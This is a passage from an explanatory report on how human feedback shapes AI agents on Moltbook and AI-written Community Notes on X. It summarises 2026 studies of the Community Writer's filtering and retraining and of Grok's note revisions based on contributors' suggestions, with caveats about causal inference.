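Owners can also pass feedback on to an agent by changing its instructions or reading material. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. One owner had set up an agent to discuss the cost of food, and widened its subject to finance after noticing that it kept responding to the same things. In the survey, 94% had changed their agent's setup, and 68% of those who answered a question about other agents' reactions said these had influenced their agent considerably. The survey covered only agents whose posts were more distinctive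 than most, and fewer than one in five of the owners contacted gave usable answers.

Moltbook doesn't record whether a person drafted or edited a post, so when an agent's posts improve after public criticism, the public data can't show whether the agent or its owner learned from the criticism.

Lai and colleagues also followed Moltbook until June. Over an agent's first four weeks, the variety of its posts fell by about 0.013 a week, on a measure where long-lived agents averaged 0.49. Agents with more distinctive posts tended to receive more replies (a rank correlation of 0.33), so we might expect agents that learn what attracts replies to become more distinctive. Instead, agents became slightly less distinctive on average. This is only weak evidence against learning, because replies don't necessarily express approval.

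### AI writers in Community Notes

Community Notes adds context to misleading posts on X. Volunteers propose notes and rate them, and an algorithm publishes a note only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. X admitted the first AI writer to the program in September 2025, but people still decide which notes appear, and their ratings give AI writers grounded feedback.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own system, the Community Writer. Over four weeks in June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that contributors rated helpful enough to publish, while using 22% of the ratings.

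Some of the feedback reaches this system through retraining. The developers trained one of its two writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. They also trained separate models to predict which posts will get a helpful note and which notes will fail.

Other feedback affects the system while it runs, without changing any model's weights:

- Before submitting a note, a checking model reads the writer's 100 most recent successful notes and 100 that contributors rejected or the system deleted. It blocks a new note that repeats a past mistake.
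- Another program checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three if it seems likely to fail.
- If a note hasn't succeeded after one hour or three hours, the system may write another for the same post.

The first two select among notes rather than improve the writing. The third is closer to a generate-and-revise loop, although the system writes a new note from scratch instead of revising the first. It submitted second notes on 1,363 posts, and 78 of those posts (5.7%) got a helpful note this way. The rate for first attempts was 7.9–10.5%, depending on how many users had asked for a note. Only posts whose first note had not succeeded got a second attempt, so the lower rate doesn't show that second notes were worse.

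The Community Writer's overall success reflects retraining, selection, speed and web research, so it doesn't measure the value of feedback alone. The same is true of another AI writer, whose notes reached helpful status 13.07% of the time. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), that is a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers achieved.

### Notes that people help to revise

X's Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, are much closer to the loops in the earlier experiments. Grok, X's language model, drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions up to 5 May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

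The most common type of suggestion challenged a claim (40.1%), as when one contributor pointed out that a video was from 2024, not 2026. The model adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources but only 1.2% of the value judgments.

The final version of a note scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first, though scores often fell from one version to the next. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback made the notes more helpful.

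Regression to the mean could explain part of this improvement. The system replaces a note more readily when contributors rate it unhelpful, so drafts with unluckily low ratings are more likely to get another version. Among 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, each extra point in the earlier version's score was associated with a change 0.67 points lower. De and colleagues attribute this to weak notes having more room to improve. Chance may also have contributed, since the change would be a full point lower if the scores were pure noise. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so the audience changed as well.

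Despite the revisions, few collaborative notes reached helpful status.

| Type of note | Reached helpful status | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |
| Written by AI alone | 14.1% | 12 |
| Written by people alone | 9.0% | 23 |

This doesn't mean that public feedback made the notes worse. Miller and colleagues report that a note needs about ten ratings in practice to reach helpful status, but the typical collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions. The posts may also have been harder to write about, since 76.5% of them had no other proposed notes.

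A fairer test would randomly assign drafts to be revised with or without contributors' suggestions, then show the results to new raters. X could probably run this test, because the Community Writer already randomly selects 10% of posts on which it may submit a note from each of its two writing models.
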